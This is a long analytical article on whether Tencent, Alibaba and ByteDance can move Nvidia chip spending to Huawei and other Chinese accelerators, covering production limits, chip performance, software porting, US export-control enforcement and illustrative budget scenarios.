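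The 950DT, Huawei's most advanced accelerator, is the important product for companies that want to replace Nvidia's best chips. Huawei designed it for training as well as inference. 数据交易网 puts 2026 output in the low hundreds of thousands and attributes the limit to the shortage of advanced memory and other parts. Xu said in October that systems built from the chip were still in testing and that large-scale deliveries would begin around the end of the year, so many of the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will probably reach customers in 2027.

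Better yields could raise chip output by almost a third in 2027, and new advanced production lines should help in the second half of the year, but a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could cancel out both gains. Doubling 950DT production to between 400,000 and 600,000 chips would be a good result for Huawei.

### What 15 billion yuan would buy

Half of Tencent's reported 30 billion yuan for Nvidia chips is 15 billion yuan. The table shows how many chips that would buy at the prices Reuters reported in September.

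| Huawei accelerator | Price per card | Earlier price | Cards for 15 billion yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | Over 250,000 yuan | About 167,000–208,000 yuan in July | 60,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Over 110,000 yuan | About 90,000 yuan in January | 136,000 |
| Ascend 950PR | Over 80,000 yuan | About 60,000 yuan in January | 187,500 |

These are upper limits, because the prices are minimums and Tencent would also need to buy servers, network equipment and cooling. If those took a third of the money, it could buy 40,000 of the 950DTs.

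Sixty thousand cards would be 20% to 30% of Huawei's 950DT output in 2026, if "low hundreds of thousands" means 200,000 to 300,000. If output doubled in 2027, the share would be 10% to 15%. Huawei could probably supply that many to a customer as large as Tencent, but other companies want the cards too.

DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 Huawei chips, according to an early September Bloomberg report summarised in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). People familiar with the plan said DeepSeek would install the chips in a data centre it is building and use them for inference. Neither company has confirmed the plan, and the report did not establish that Huawei had set aside any production for it. At 250,000 yuan each, 160,000 chips would cost 40 billion yuan, four-fifths of the roughly 50 billion that DeepSeek raised in June.

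DeepSeek and Tencent together would need 220,000 chips. If Alibaba and ByteDance each bought 60,000 as well, the four companies would need 340,000, more than Huawei's estimated 2026 output of 950DTs. Even if output doubled in 2027, they would take 57% to 85% of it, leaving between 60,000 and 260,000 chips for all other customers, including state-funded data centres that have to use Chinese chips. Z.AI, for example, completed a one-gigawatt data centre in July but had installed only about 10,000 Chinese accelerators there by September.

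The example overstates some of the demand. DeepSeek's delivery may take more than a year, and parts of its site may not open until the end of 2027 or early 2028, so Huawei could deliver many of the chips later. Alibaba plans to rely mainly on T-Head, and ByteDance has other suppliers. But those suppliers also need wafers and HBM, so buying T-Head chips instead of Huawei's would reduce demand on Huawei but may increase demand on the foundry.

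Tencent could also buy from smaller designers, but 15 billion yuan would be a huge order for them. Stockbrokers expect five listed Chinese AI chip companies to have combined revenue of 25.7 billion yuan in 2026, 王 reports. Tencent's order would be 58% of that, and the companies would have to find the manufacturing capacity to fill it.

### Higher prices and longer queues

Some of the redirected money will pay for higher prices rather than more chips. Huawei raised its quoted price for the 950DT by 20% to 50% in two months. 15 billion yuan would have bought about 72,000 to 90,000 of the chips in July and 60,000 in September. Another 20% increase would cut the number to 50,000. Other suppliers have reportedly raised prices too, although Cambricon told a Chinese newspaper that it had announced no increase. SMIC has also raised its wafer prices.

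Zhao has said that SMIC first honours the commitments it and its customers have already made to each other, and that a new customer cannot get ahead of them by offering to pay more. This favours Huawei and other designers with long-term agreements. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that SMIC has already been giving more of its capacity to Chinese customers, who provided 90.8% of its revenue in the third quarter. It therefore has few foreign orders left to displace.

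New chip designs face an extra delay. Foundries usually keep about 5% of their capacity for engineering and research, including the trial runs that designers need to find faults before mass production. SMIC slowed this work in the third quarter to finish urgent orders. If ByteDance wanted to move a chip to SMIC, it could wait months for a trial run before joining the queue for production.

Chip designers choose which customers get their finished chips, and large buyers have an advantage. Iluvatar CoreX diverted to ByteDance GPUs that it had meant to use itself. Tencent is also a valuable customer for Huawei. Tencent and ByteDance may still have to outbid DeepSeek for Huawei's cards. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said he would not mind paying double for them and that capacity was the only obstacle, according to 虎嗅网's summary of 王's article.

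Alibaba has the safest position of the three if T-Head's capacity is as secure as the supply-chain source suggested, because it does not have to compete with other buyers for T-Head's chips. Even so, Wu, its chief executive, told investors in November that computing power in China would probably be scarcest in 2027 and 2028.

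## Can Chinese chips do the work of Nvidia's?

Huawei's Ascend 950DT does about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H200 and about one-seventeenth as many as Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin. Its memory is much closer to the H200's, and memory often matters more than calculating speed when a chatbot writes an answer. Chinese chips can therefore take over a lot of this work, which is called inference. There is less evidence that they can train the largest models, which Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

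### How the chips compare

The table gives each chip's speed with 8-bit numbers (FP8), which companies use for inference and increasingly for training. One petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations per second. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip reads its own memory, and link speed is how fast it exchanges data with other chips. A dash means the designer has not confirmed a figure.

| Chip | FP8 speed (petaFLOPS) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link speed | Power | Status in early December 2026 |
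|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 2.0 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 700 W | On sale since 2024, but no longer shipping to China |
| Nvidia Rubin | 17.5 | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s | Reportedly 1,800–2,300 W | Shipping, but not to China |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1.0 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 2.0 TB/s | – | Large deliveries due around the end of 2026 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | 2.0 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | 2.2 TB/s | – | Announced, due in early 2027 |
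| T-Head Zhenwu V900 | – | 216 GB | – | 1.2 TB/s | – | Announced, due in early 2027 |
| Cambricon 690 | – | 196 GB | – | – | – | Next flagship, no confirmed date |
| Enflame L600 | – | 144 GB | 3.6 TB/s | – | – | Announced in 2025 |
| ByteDance SeedChip | – | – | – | – | – | For ByteDance's own inference |

The 950DT's figures come from *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* by Huawei's Eric Xu (2025), the 960DT's from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), and the V900's from Jessie Wu's *T-Head unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip* (2026). Like Nvidia's published specifications, these are the designers' own numbers, and the speeds are theoretical peaks that real programs do not reach.

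Tencent would need about 20,000 of the 950DTs to match the calculating speed of 10,000 H200s, but only 12,000 to match their memory bandwidth. Which number matters depends on the work. When a chatbot answers a question, the chip first processes the whole prompt at once, a stage called prefill, and calculating speed limits how fast it can do this. It then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, a stage called decode. Memory bandwidth limits the speed of decode because the chip has to read much of the model from memory for every token.

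Huawei designed a separate chip for each stage of inference. The 950PR has cheaper, slower memory and is for prefill and recommendation systems, while the 950DT is for decode and training. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance could use the cheaper 950PR for their recommendation systems.

The three companies would also give up newer Nvidia chips that they rented or hoped to rent. In November Nvidia called the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin chips, its most advanced platform. Oracle's cloud, from which Tencent reportedly leases GPUs, already runs some of these racks, according to 钛媒体's *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录*. Rubin has more than five times the 950DT's memory bandwidth and 17.5 times its computing speed.

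Huawei said in September that Ascend 950 supernodes, groups of chips that work as one machine, were in commercial use, but Xu said in October that systems built from the 950DT were still in testing. Both statements could be true if the supernodes in use contained the 950PR or went to a few early customers. Huawei also planned to rent out Ascend 950 clusters through its cloud from 30 September in China and from 30 November abroad, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026).

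Alibaba calls the V900 the most powerful AI chip in China, but its announcement did not give the chip's speed (Downing, 2026, *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator*). T-Head says only that the V900 performs three times as well as its predecessor, the M890. *Alibaba’s T-Head builds China’s Nvidia alternative* (Peddie) puts the M890 at 0.6 petaFLOPS with 16-bit numbers, so three times that would be 1.8 petaFLOPS.

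If the 1.8 petaFLOPS figure is also for 16-bit numbers, the V900 could probably reach about 3.6 at FP8, nearly twice the H200's speed. If 1.8 is instead the V900's FP8 speed, and T-Head compared it with the old chip's 16-bit speed, the V900 would be slightly slower than the H200. In both cases it would be faster than the 950DT but only a tenth to a fifth as fast as Rubin.

*Chinese company unveils new-generation AI chip* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the V900 should go on sale in the first quarter of 2027, two quarters earlier than the plan TrendForce reported after T-Head unveiled the M890 in May. Eddie Wu said in August that T-Head would send its next chip's finished design to the foundry in the second half of the year (TechNode, *Alibaba expects second-generation T-Head chip to tape out and enter production*, 2026). If he meant the V900, T-Head has little time to correct a fault in the first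 samples.

### How Huawei makes up for weaker chips

Xu said in his 2025 speech that mainland China would lag in process nodes for "a relatively long time". Huawei compensates by linking more chips. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD connects up to 8,192 of the 950DTs in 160 cabinets, which together deliver 8 exaFLOPS at FP8. Nvidia's NVL72 delivers about 1.26 exaFLOPS in one rack.

One Rubin chip is therefore as fast as 17.5 of the 950DTs, but a full Huawei system is more than six times as fast as a full Nvidia rack because it contains 114 times as many chips. Xu put that last ratio at 57 because he counted the two processor dies in each Nvidia chip separately.

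A customer could also get 8 exaFLOPS from seven Nvidia racks. But all 8,192 chips in Huawei's system share fast links, while data moving between Nvidia racks uses a slower network. The faster links help when a model is too large for one Nvidia rack or when its parts have to exchange data constantly.

Huawei has not published the power use of the whole Atlas 950, so the best available comparison uses an older Huawei system, the CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend 910C chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the CloudMatrix used about 560 kilowatts and Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 about 145. Huawei's system was about 1.7 times as fast with 16-bit numbers but used 3.9 times as much power, or 2.3 times as much energy per calculation.

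The electricity is affordable. At 0.5 yuan per kilowatt-hour, running a CloudMatrix 384 for a year would cost about 2.5 million yuan, while its chips would cost more than 42 million yuan at Huawei's September price. The site's power supply is a bigger problem, because a data centre with a fixed supply could do less than half as much computing with CloudMatrix systems as with GB200 racks.

The links use a lot of this power. Copper cables can connect two cabinets at most, according to Xu, so a system of 160 cabinets needs optical links, which turn electrical signals into light and back. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that Huawei's next system will replace 40,000 standard optical modules with 5,500 new units, which the company says will save more than 550 kilowatts. Across the system's 4,096 chips, that is about 134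 watts per chip, nearly a fifth of what an H200 uses.

### Why training is harder to move than inference

To train a large model, a company divides the data and usually the model among thousands of chips. The chips calculate for a few seconds, exchange results, update the model and start the next step. Every chip has to wait for the slowest one, so one bad link can delay the whole cluster.

Slower chips make this harder because a company needs more of them. Suppose 1,000 chips calculate for nine seconds in each step and exchange results for one. If a company replaced them with 2,000 chips that were half as fast, the calculations would still take nine seconds. But if exchanging results among more chips took two seconds, each step would take 11 seconds instead of 10, even though the cluster's theoretical speed would be the same.

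More chips also mean more failures. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half hour. After each failure, engineers or software must find the fault and restart the run from the last saved copy of the model. In inference, a failed chip interrupts only its own small group, and the company can send users' questions to another group.

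Optical links add to the risk because they fail more often than copper ones. Xu said Huawei had made its optical links 100 times more reliable and they could detect a fault and switch to another path within about 100 nanoseconds. Huawei also says its next supernode will be available 99.8% of the time, or all but about 17 hours a year. Customers can check these claims only after running the systems at full size for months.

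### Moving software from CUDA

Software may be a bigger obstacle than the chips' speed, according to eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China* (2026). Most developers write their models in PyTorch, an open-source toolkit. On Nvidia hardware, PyTorch passes each operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, to a kernel, a small program written for that operation. Nvidia and its users have spent nearly twenty years writing and improving CUDA kernels.

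CANN is Huawei's equivalent of CUDA. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of serving models on Ascend chips, describes torch_npu, a PyTorch add-on that passes operations to CANN's kernels. If CANN has every kernel a model needs, developers may have to change only a few lines of their code.

But large AI companies write their own CUDA kernels for the parts of a model that use the most computing, and these do not run on Ascend chips. An Ascend core has one unit for multiplying tables of numbers, another for simpler calculations, and an engine that moves data through the chip's memory. A good kernel keeps all three busy at once. A kernel that copies the structure of the CUDA version may give the right answer but run much slower than the chip allows.

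The engineers then have to replace NCCL, Nvidia's software for exchanging data between chips, with Huawei's version, HCCL. They also have to decide again how to divide the model among the chips, because Ascend chips differ from Nvidia's in memory size and link speed. Before starting a large run, they usually train a smaller model on both kinds of chip and compare the results. The chips may round numbers slightly differently, and over months of training these differences can grow into a serious error.

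*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) gives a small example of such a port. The researchers had used Nvidia GPUs to develop a way of training models to reason more briefly, and they repeated the training on one server with eight Ascend 910B chips. The Ascend chips did not support a PyTorch feature that speeds up programs, so the researchers turned it off. They also stopped splitting the model's calculations between chips and changed part of the model's code. The trained model got 94.69% of 1,319 school mathematics problems right, about the same as the original. The port worked, but the model had only 7 billion parameters, and using a single server avoids most of the problems of a large cluster.

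Companies also have to keep the new version up to date. Many use vLLM, an open-source program for running models, and Ascend users need a separate plug-in that rewrites large parts of it. The field study found that the plug-in supports only some of the features available on Nvidia chips, and that the supported features vary from version to version. When a developer releases a model with a new design, Ascend users may have to wait for someone to adapt the plug-in.

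This can take months even with Huawei's help. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Huawei's research teams worked until the end of April to bring inference on the 910B and 910C up to what customers needed, Xu said. Huawei has since promised to publish most of CANN's code so customers can fix faults themselves. It also added a programming method for the Ascend 950 that resembles Nvidia's, which should make new kernels easier to write. Alibaba has an advantage because the same group designs the Qwen models and the Zhenwu chips and can adapt each to the other.

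### Models that run on Chinese chips

Chinese chips already run some of the country's largest models. *平头哥发布新一代AI芯片真武V900，明春上市* (赵, 2026) reports that T-Head's M890 supernodes have run Qwen3.8 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, each with more than two trillion parameters. At 8 bits per parameter, a two-trillion-parameter model needs 2,000 gigabytes of memory, so holding one copy takes at least 14 M890s. T-Head did not say how fast the models ran or what they cost to run. Moonshot may also have trained Kimi K3 on other chips.

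The most impressive speed claim comes from MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, which says its M4 model generates 1,589 tokens per second per chip on the 950DT, matching rival models on Nvidia's GB300 (Downing, 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). This is surprising because the GB300 has twice the memory bandwidth and five times the FP8 speed.

The likely explanation is that M4 needs less work per token than the models MiniMax compared it with. It also moves part of its working data from the chip's scarce HBM to cheaper solid-state drives. A fair test of the chips would run M4 on both. MiniMax's result is still useful to chip buyers, though, because it suggests that a model designed around the 950DT can serve many users at a competitive speed.

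### Models trained on Chinese chips

Huawei has published the most detailed evidence on training. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes training a model with 135 billion parameters on 8,192 of the company's Ascend chips. The model is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token.

Many leading models are instead mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. They need less calculation, but the chips have to exchange more data because each token must be sent to the chips that hold the parameters it uses. In *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), Huawei reported training a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips. The chips reached 30% model FLOPs utilisation, the share of their theoretical speed used for the model's own calculations. The rest was lost to waiting, moving data and other overhead.

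Meta reported 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 on H100s, but Llama 3.1 is a dense model, which is easier to train efficiently, so Huawei's 30% is respectable. Huawei's researchers also said their model performed about as well as DeepSeek R1, released four months earlier. This is good evidence that Ascend chips can train a large model, although Huawei measured the results itself and had help from the chips' designers. The cluster was also small by current standards. Tencent's reported lease from Oracle covers about 17 times as many chips.

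*MindVL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later Huawei paper, is less informative about the chips. It describes models trained on Ascend hardware to handle images as well as text, and reports that the largest matched Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B with 3% of the training data. Needing less data is mainly an achievement of the training method. The largest model also has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion at a time, the same as DeepSeek V3. This suggests that Huawei built on DeepSeek's model, which had been trained on Nvidia chips.

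Alibaba's statement that it is training the next Qwen on T-Head's chips matters more for 2027, because Qwen is a leading model and Alibaba is one of the three buyers. The training cannot be using mass-produced V900s, so most of it is probably running on the M890 or older chips. In January, industry insiders rated one of the older chips, the 810E, as comparable to Nvidia's H20, and Alibaba was already running it in clusters of 10,000, according to TechNode (2026).

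Such clusters are large enough for serious training. A cluster of 10,000 M890s could complete the DeepSeek V3 training run in about 19 days, using about 4.6 million chip-hours, if the chips worked as efficiently as the H800s originally used. This estimate does not show that Alibaba can train the much more demanding models of 2026 at a competitive speed.

Alibaba has not said how many chips it is using, how often the run fails, or whether the run also uses Nvidia chips. "Training" could mean the whole process or only the later stages, which adjust an existing model and need less computing. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in the same week as its November results, ABC News reported, so outsiders will probably have to wait for that model's successor to judge the claim.

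DeepSeek has had less success with Huawei's chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips but ran into persistent technical problems, even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia for training. DeepSeek later reportedly trained V4 mainly on rented H200s and used Huawei chips mostly for inference. The 160,000 Huawei chips it now reportedly wants are also for inference. DeepSeek has some of China's best engineers and had official encouragement to use Huawei, so its choice of Nvidia suggests that Nvidia's chips were still much better for training.

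The V4 report and Alibaba's statement can both be true. DeepSeek made its choice before large deliveries of the 950DT, the first Ascend chip that Huawei designed for FP8 training, and Alibaba can change its own chips to suit Qwen. Tencent is closer to DeepSeek's position because it buys most of its Chinese chips from other companies.

### Whether the gap is narrowing

Nvidia's lead over Huawei grew in 2026 and should shrink in early 2027, then grow again if both companies keep to their plans. The table compares their best chips for training at each point. The figures for Rubin Ultra come from Nvidia's March 2025 roadmap and may have changed.

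| Time | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's lead in calculating speed | Nvidia's lead in memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Ascend 910C | Blackwell | 6 times | 2.5 times |
| Late 2026 | Ascend 950DT | Rubin | 17.5 times | 5.5 times |
| Early 2027 | Ascend 960DT | Rubin | 9 times | 2.3 times |
| Late 2027 | Ascend 960DT | Rubin Ultra | 17 times | 3.3 times |

The speeds are for FP8, except the 910C's, which is for 16-bit numbers because that chip has no FP8 mode. Nvidia's smaller lead in memory bandwidth is another reason to expect Chinese chips to do better at inference than at training.

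In 2025 Xu planned to release the Ascend 960 in the fourth quarter of 2027, but Huawei now expects to release the 960DT in the first quarter of that year. The earlier date gives Tencent and ByteDance a reason to delay some purchases, since the 960DT should have twice the 950DT's speed and more than twice its memory bandwidth. Huawei will need a lot of HBM to meet that date, because each 960DT has as much memory as two 950DTs.

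However, Huawei has shrunk the system that uses the chip. In 2025, it planned to link 15,488 Ascend 960s and reach 30 exaFLOPS at FP8. The version it presented in September 2026 links 4,096 and reaches 8 exaFLOPS, matching the Atlas 950 while using half as many chips. Huawei did not explain the change. Smaller systems are easier to build and keep running, and customers can still connect several of them over a slower network.

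Huawei has also changed its plans for the Ascend 970, due in 2028. It lowered the chip's planned FP8 speed from 4 petaFLOPS to 3.6 and raised the planned 4-bit speed from 8 petaFLOPS to 14. Companies use 4-bit numbers mostly for inference, so Huawei seems to be prioritizing inference.

The Ascend 980 should double the 970's FP8 speed to 7.2 petaFLOPS in 2029. That would still be less than half the speed of the Rubin chips Nvidia is shipping now.

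## How much of the Nvidia spending is likely to move?

The less Nvidia computing Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance can get in 2027, the more money they will try to move to Chinese suppliers. How much they can get depends on how strictly BIS enforces the November rule, which Nvidia chips stay legal to buy or rent, and what Beijing and Congress do next.

### How BIS could catch a breach

Customs records show when a server crosses a border, but not when ByteDance rents one in Malaysia, so BIS has to identify the tenant in other ways. Operators will name their tenants when they apply for licences, and suppliers have to investigate their customers. BIS can also learn from lenders, former employees and journalists. The Wall Street Journal, for example, identified ByteDance as the main tenant of Aolani in Malaysia.

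Large tenants are easier to find than small ones. Nvidia's GB200 racks use about 2 kilowatts per chip, so 100,000 leased Blackwell chips would need about 200 megawatts, nearly a tenth of the data-centre capacity contracted in Johor. Tencent could not easily hide a lease of that size behind a reseller. A start-up renting 1,000 chips through two intermediaries might go unnoticed for a long time.

BIS has few people to check where American goods end up. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that the agency had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. These officers need the host government's cooperation to inspect a site.

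Its record on smuggled chips is also poor. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Part of their evidence is that China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sends them, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures.

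The trade category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than most ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the suspicious trade was worth about $11 billion or more in 2026. If BIS missed that much hardware, it could miss a lot of remote use too.

Some of the business that worries Washington was apparently legal, though, so weak enforcement does not explain it. Chng (2026), in *Jensen is out but Nvidia chips still hard to control*, writes that Megaspeed of Singapore bought at least $4.8 billion of Nvidia-based equipment in under two years and rented computing to Chinese customers including Alibaba. She writes that it had broken no law on the public record. A company doing the same today would need licences, and BIS could act against it without proving that any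 chip had gone to China.

Suppliers may do much of the enforcing themselves. Nanos and colleagues cite a report in the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries named in the rule. Without servers, an operator can't expand for Tencent, even if BIS never inspects it.

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the rule does not specify how the government will measure its success. The companies will have to judge how strict the rule is from the licences BIS grants and the penalties it imposes.

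### Licences and the February deadline

BIS reportedly approved some H200 sales with a cap for each customer, and it might treat rented computing the same way. For example, it could license a fixed number of chips for inference, require the operator to report how the customer uses them, and refuse large new clusters for training.

BIS may also be more willing to let an existing service continue than to approve a new one. In guidance dated 31 May, BIS (2026) told genuine data-centre operators that they did not have to stop ongoing use if they otherwise followed the regulations. The November rule is stricter, and existing operators may not get their licences by the 17 February 2027 deadline. Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of export applications were stuck at BIS.

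Before the deadline, an operator has to identify the ultimate parent of each customer, including the customers of any reseller. It then has to add up the computing it supplies to Chinese companies across its linked sites and work out how much of that is exempt recommendation work. Suppose an operator rents Tencent 3,000 H100s to train language models, which is about four times the limit. The operator can apply for a licence, cut Tencent back to about 760 chips, or end the contract.

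Some operators seem to have little hope of a licence. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that data centres with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. American-owned companies may be the easiest buyers because they do not need a licence for transfers within Malaysia or Singapore. If an operator sells its chips, a later licence will not restore that capacity for Tencent.

### Singapore and Malaysia

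Both governments have acted against smuggling, but neither has committed to enforcing American export rules in general. In February 2025 a Singaporean minister told parliament that the country had no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it would not tolerate companies using deception to evade them. Singapore charged three men with fraud that month over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, and The Information reports that it has since filed new charges.

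In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits for exports and transhipments of advanced American AI chips. The requirement helps BIS track chips that leave Malaysia, but it doesn't cover chips that stay in Johor and serve customers in China. Malaysia has a large data-centre industry to protect, so it might cooperate with inspections if that helped local operators get chips, and cooperate less if BIS refused most of their applications.

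### Nvidia computing that stays legal to rent

A Chinese company can still rent a small cluster without a licence, but that would use very little of a budget like Tencent's. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, 760 H100s cost about $13 million a year, or 89 million yuan. Tencent would need nearly 340 clusters of that size to spend 30 billion yuan.

The exemption for recommendation systems has no limit on computing power, so it could be worth much more, especially to ByteDance. It best protects services that already have their chips, or that run outside the five countries where importing new ones may need a licence anyway.

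Data centres in the United States are another option. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can still legally build them and use them from abroad. However, the Pentagon put Tencent on its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, which could make American landlords and lenders wary. A large Chinese training cluster there would also be an obvious target for Congress.

### The RTX Pro 5500

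The main Nvidia product that Chinese companies can still hope to buy directly is the RTX Pro 5500, a workstation card weak enough to comply with US export limits. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), a Reuters story from 20 October, cites two people who said the three companies had ordered more than three million cards at about $11,400 each. Orders from all Chinese customers exceeded six million cards.

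In early November, *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order* (Tom's Hardware) cited a Bloomberg report that put the Chinese orders at $70 billion. At about $11,000 a card, that is 6.4 million cards, so the two reports are roughly consistent.

But these orders are far larger than the companies' budgets could support. The three companies' combined capital expenditure has recently run at around 650 billion yuan a year. Spending $35 billion (about 233 billion yuan) would put more than a third of that into a single compromise product. If Tencent placed a third of the orders, its cards would cost about 76 billion yuan, two and a half times the 30 billion it reportedly planned to spend on Nvidia chips.

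The companies probably ordered many more cards than they want because they expected to receive only a small share of their orders. One of Reuters's sources said Nvidia had told partners they might get 5% to 10% of what they asked for. A company that wants 100,000 cards and expects to receive a tenth of its order has reason to order a million.

At those rates the three companies would receive 150,000 to 300,000 cards, worth about 11 billion to 23 billion yuan. Deliveries may start slowly. Bloomberg's sources expected only tens of thousands of cards, about 1% of the orders, to reach China over the following few months.

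According to one of Reuters's sources, Nvidia could make at most three million of the cards worldwide in 2027. It has more profitable uses for its manufacturing capacity, and Kwon (2026), in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*, expects it to devote much of its TSMC capacity to Rubin. Nvidia planned to supply samples of the cards in December 2026 and begin commercial shipments in the first quarter of 2027. It made these plans before the November rule and has since stopped shipping the H200 to China, so even the reduced deliveries are uncertain.

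Demand for the card shows how short of computing power the buyers are. Kwon reports that it performs about as well as the RTX 6000D, which Chinese companies avoided in 2025 because they thought it was too expensive for its performance. Nvidia has discontinued the RTX 6000D, and its price in China has since doubled.

The companies want the RTX Pro 5500 mainly for inference, which is also what Chinese chips do best. Each card Nvidia delivers could therefore take a sale from Huawei or Cambricon, while doing little to replace the training clusters that Chinese companies rented abroad.

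### What Beijing might do

The countermeasures that China's commerce ministry has threatened could raise or lower Nvidia's share of the spending. A penalty or a purchasing ban would drive more money to Chinese suppliers, and China's market regulator made a preliminary finding in September 2025 that Nvidia had broken antitrust law. But Beijing could also press Washington to relax the rule. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on rare earths, metals that many electronics factories need, then suspended them weeks later after a deal with the Trump administration.

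If Washington did relent, Beijing would probably let companies buy some Nvidia chips, but not as many as they wanted. Liu's *China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount of Nvidia* cites two people with direct knowledge of a plan, made before the November rule, to let some of the biggest AI companies buy a small number of H200s to ease a shortage caused by soaring demand. The plan suggests that Beijing wants Nvidia chips to fill only the gaps that Chinese suppliers cannot, and wants to keep most of the market for those suppliers.

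Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips abroad on a large scale even while Beijing was discouraging or blocking imports. Nvidia would probably regain more business from the three companies if BIS licensed more of these rentals than if it only approved H200 sales, because Chinese officials could still block those sales.

### Bills in Congress

Three measures in Congress could change the companies' plans, but none had become law by early December 2026. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, would give BIS a stronger legal basis for controlling remote access and could let it restrict Chinese use of data centres inside the United States.

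The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American controls on sales of chipmaking equipment to China. If it worked, SMIC would find it harder to expand, leaving fewer Chinese chips for Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance to buy. The companies could then end up moving less of their spending from Nvidia than they wanted to.

As of 3 December, Congress was also considering adding stricter chip controls to its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). This may be the quickest way to pass them, because Congress passes a defence bill every year and often attaches other measures to it. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then must be reintroduced. The companies may therefore know BIS's first licensing decisions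 before they know what Congress will do.

### Three cases for Tencent's 30 billion yuan

The following cases are illustrations, not forecasts. They all assume a budget of exactly 30 billion yuan, although the reported figure was a minimum. They also assume that Chinese suppliers can deliver at most 12 billion yuan of extra hardware to Tencent in 2027. That amount would buy 48,000 Ascend 950DTs at Huawei's September price, excluding servers and networking.

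**If enforcement is lenient**, BIS licenses most existing rentals and some new ones. Tencent moves a fifth of the budget in case the policy changes again, and Chinese suppliers can fill the whole order.

Under **strict enforcement**, BIS refuses licences for large clusters. Tencent tries to move half the budget, the most it is reportedly considering. It receives 75,000 RTX Pro 5500 cards, 7.5% of an assumed order for a million, and pays 5.7 billion yuan for them. It spends another 3.3 billion yuan on recommendation work and other computing that needs no licence.

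Tencent could lose all access to Nvidia chips if Washington closes the remaining routes, Nvidia withdraws or Beijing bans purchases. Reuters's sources said that "most" of the budget would then shift to Chinese suppliers, which is taken here as 80%.

| Billion yuan | Lenient | Strict | Loss of all access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent tries to move | 6 | 15 | 24 |
| Chinese suppliers deliver | 6 | 12 | 12 |
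| Nvidia hardware and rentals | 24 | 9 | 0 |
| Unspent or postponed | 0 | 9 | 18 |

If Tencent loses all access, it tries to move 9 billion yuan more than in the strict case, but Chinese suppliers sell it nothing more because they already reach their limit in the strict case. The result depends heavily on that limit. If they could deliver 20 billion yuan of extra hardware, they would sell Tencent 15 billion in the strict case, leaving 6 billion unspent, and 20 billion if it lost all access, leaving 10 billion unspent.

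Conditions in early December look closer to the strict case than to the lenient one. Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200, server makers are holding back deliveries to Southeast Asia, and operators are trying to sell their chips. Suppliers may be this cautious partly because BIS hasn't yet shown what it will approve. If BIS licenses several large Chinese rentals before 17 February, Tencent could keep much more of its budget with Nvidia. If the deadline passes with few approvals, Tencent will probably try to move close to half of its budget and be unable to spend some of that money.
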